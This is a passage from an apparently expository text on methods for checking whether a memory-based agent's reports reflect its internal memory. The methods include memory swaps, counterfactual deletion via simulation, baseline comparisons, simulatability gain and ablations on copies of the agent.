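With such copies, researchers can change the hidden state while keeping the words the same. They could take one memory recorded after the robot saw a parcel in the blue room and another recorded after it saw the parcel in the red room, and pair each with the same current view. Any difference between the reports would then come from memory. An ordinary decoder would also pass this test, so researchers should also copy parts of one memory into the other, as Guo and colleagues did with activations, and check whether the report changes along with the action.

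Testing the effect of an old event is much harder. Suppose researchers suspect that the robot avoids a corridor because of a collision three months ago. They could delete the collision from the recorded observations and recompute the memory, but the record would still contain three months of detours that the collision caused. They would need a simulator to generate what would have happened without the collision, and the result would depend on how well the simulator modelled the building and the people in it. The same problem arises when researchers delete a message from a language-model agent's history but keep the agent's later responses to it.

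The outside model used for comparison should also get the robot's complete history or memory state. If it sees only the last 1,000 steps, the robot may do better just because it remembers a parcel from 10,000 steps ago. An earlier version of the same robot would be a more demanding comparison, since a different network may not be able to use that memory well.

Simulatability gain, the improvement in observers' predictions when they see an agent's report, suits DaxDucks well. Observers could predict which room the agent would enter if its instruction named a different duck, first without its report and then with it. Researchers could then check the predictions by running a copy of the agent with the same memory and the changed instruction in the simulator. Without a simulator, they would have to wait for a similar situation, and the agent's memory would have changed by then.

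Experiments that disable components should also be run on copies of the agent, because damaging a working robot's memory could destroy information it can't recover. Larger networks are harder to test. Tomaszewski's network had 276 possible pairs of components, while a memory of 512 units has 130,816, so researchers could test only a tiny share and would have to rely on the self-model for the rest. If the agent kept learning, they would also need to repeat old experiments, because a redundant unit might later become essential.
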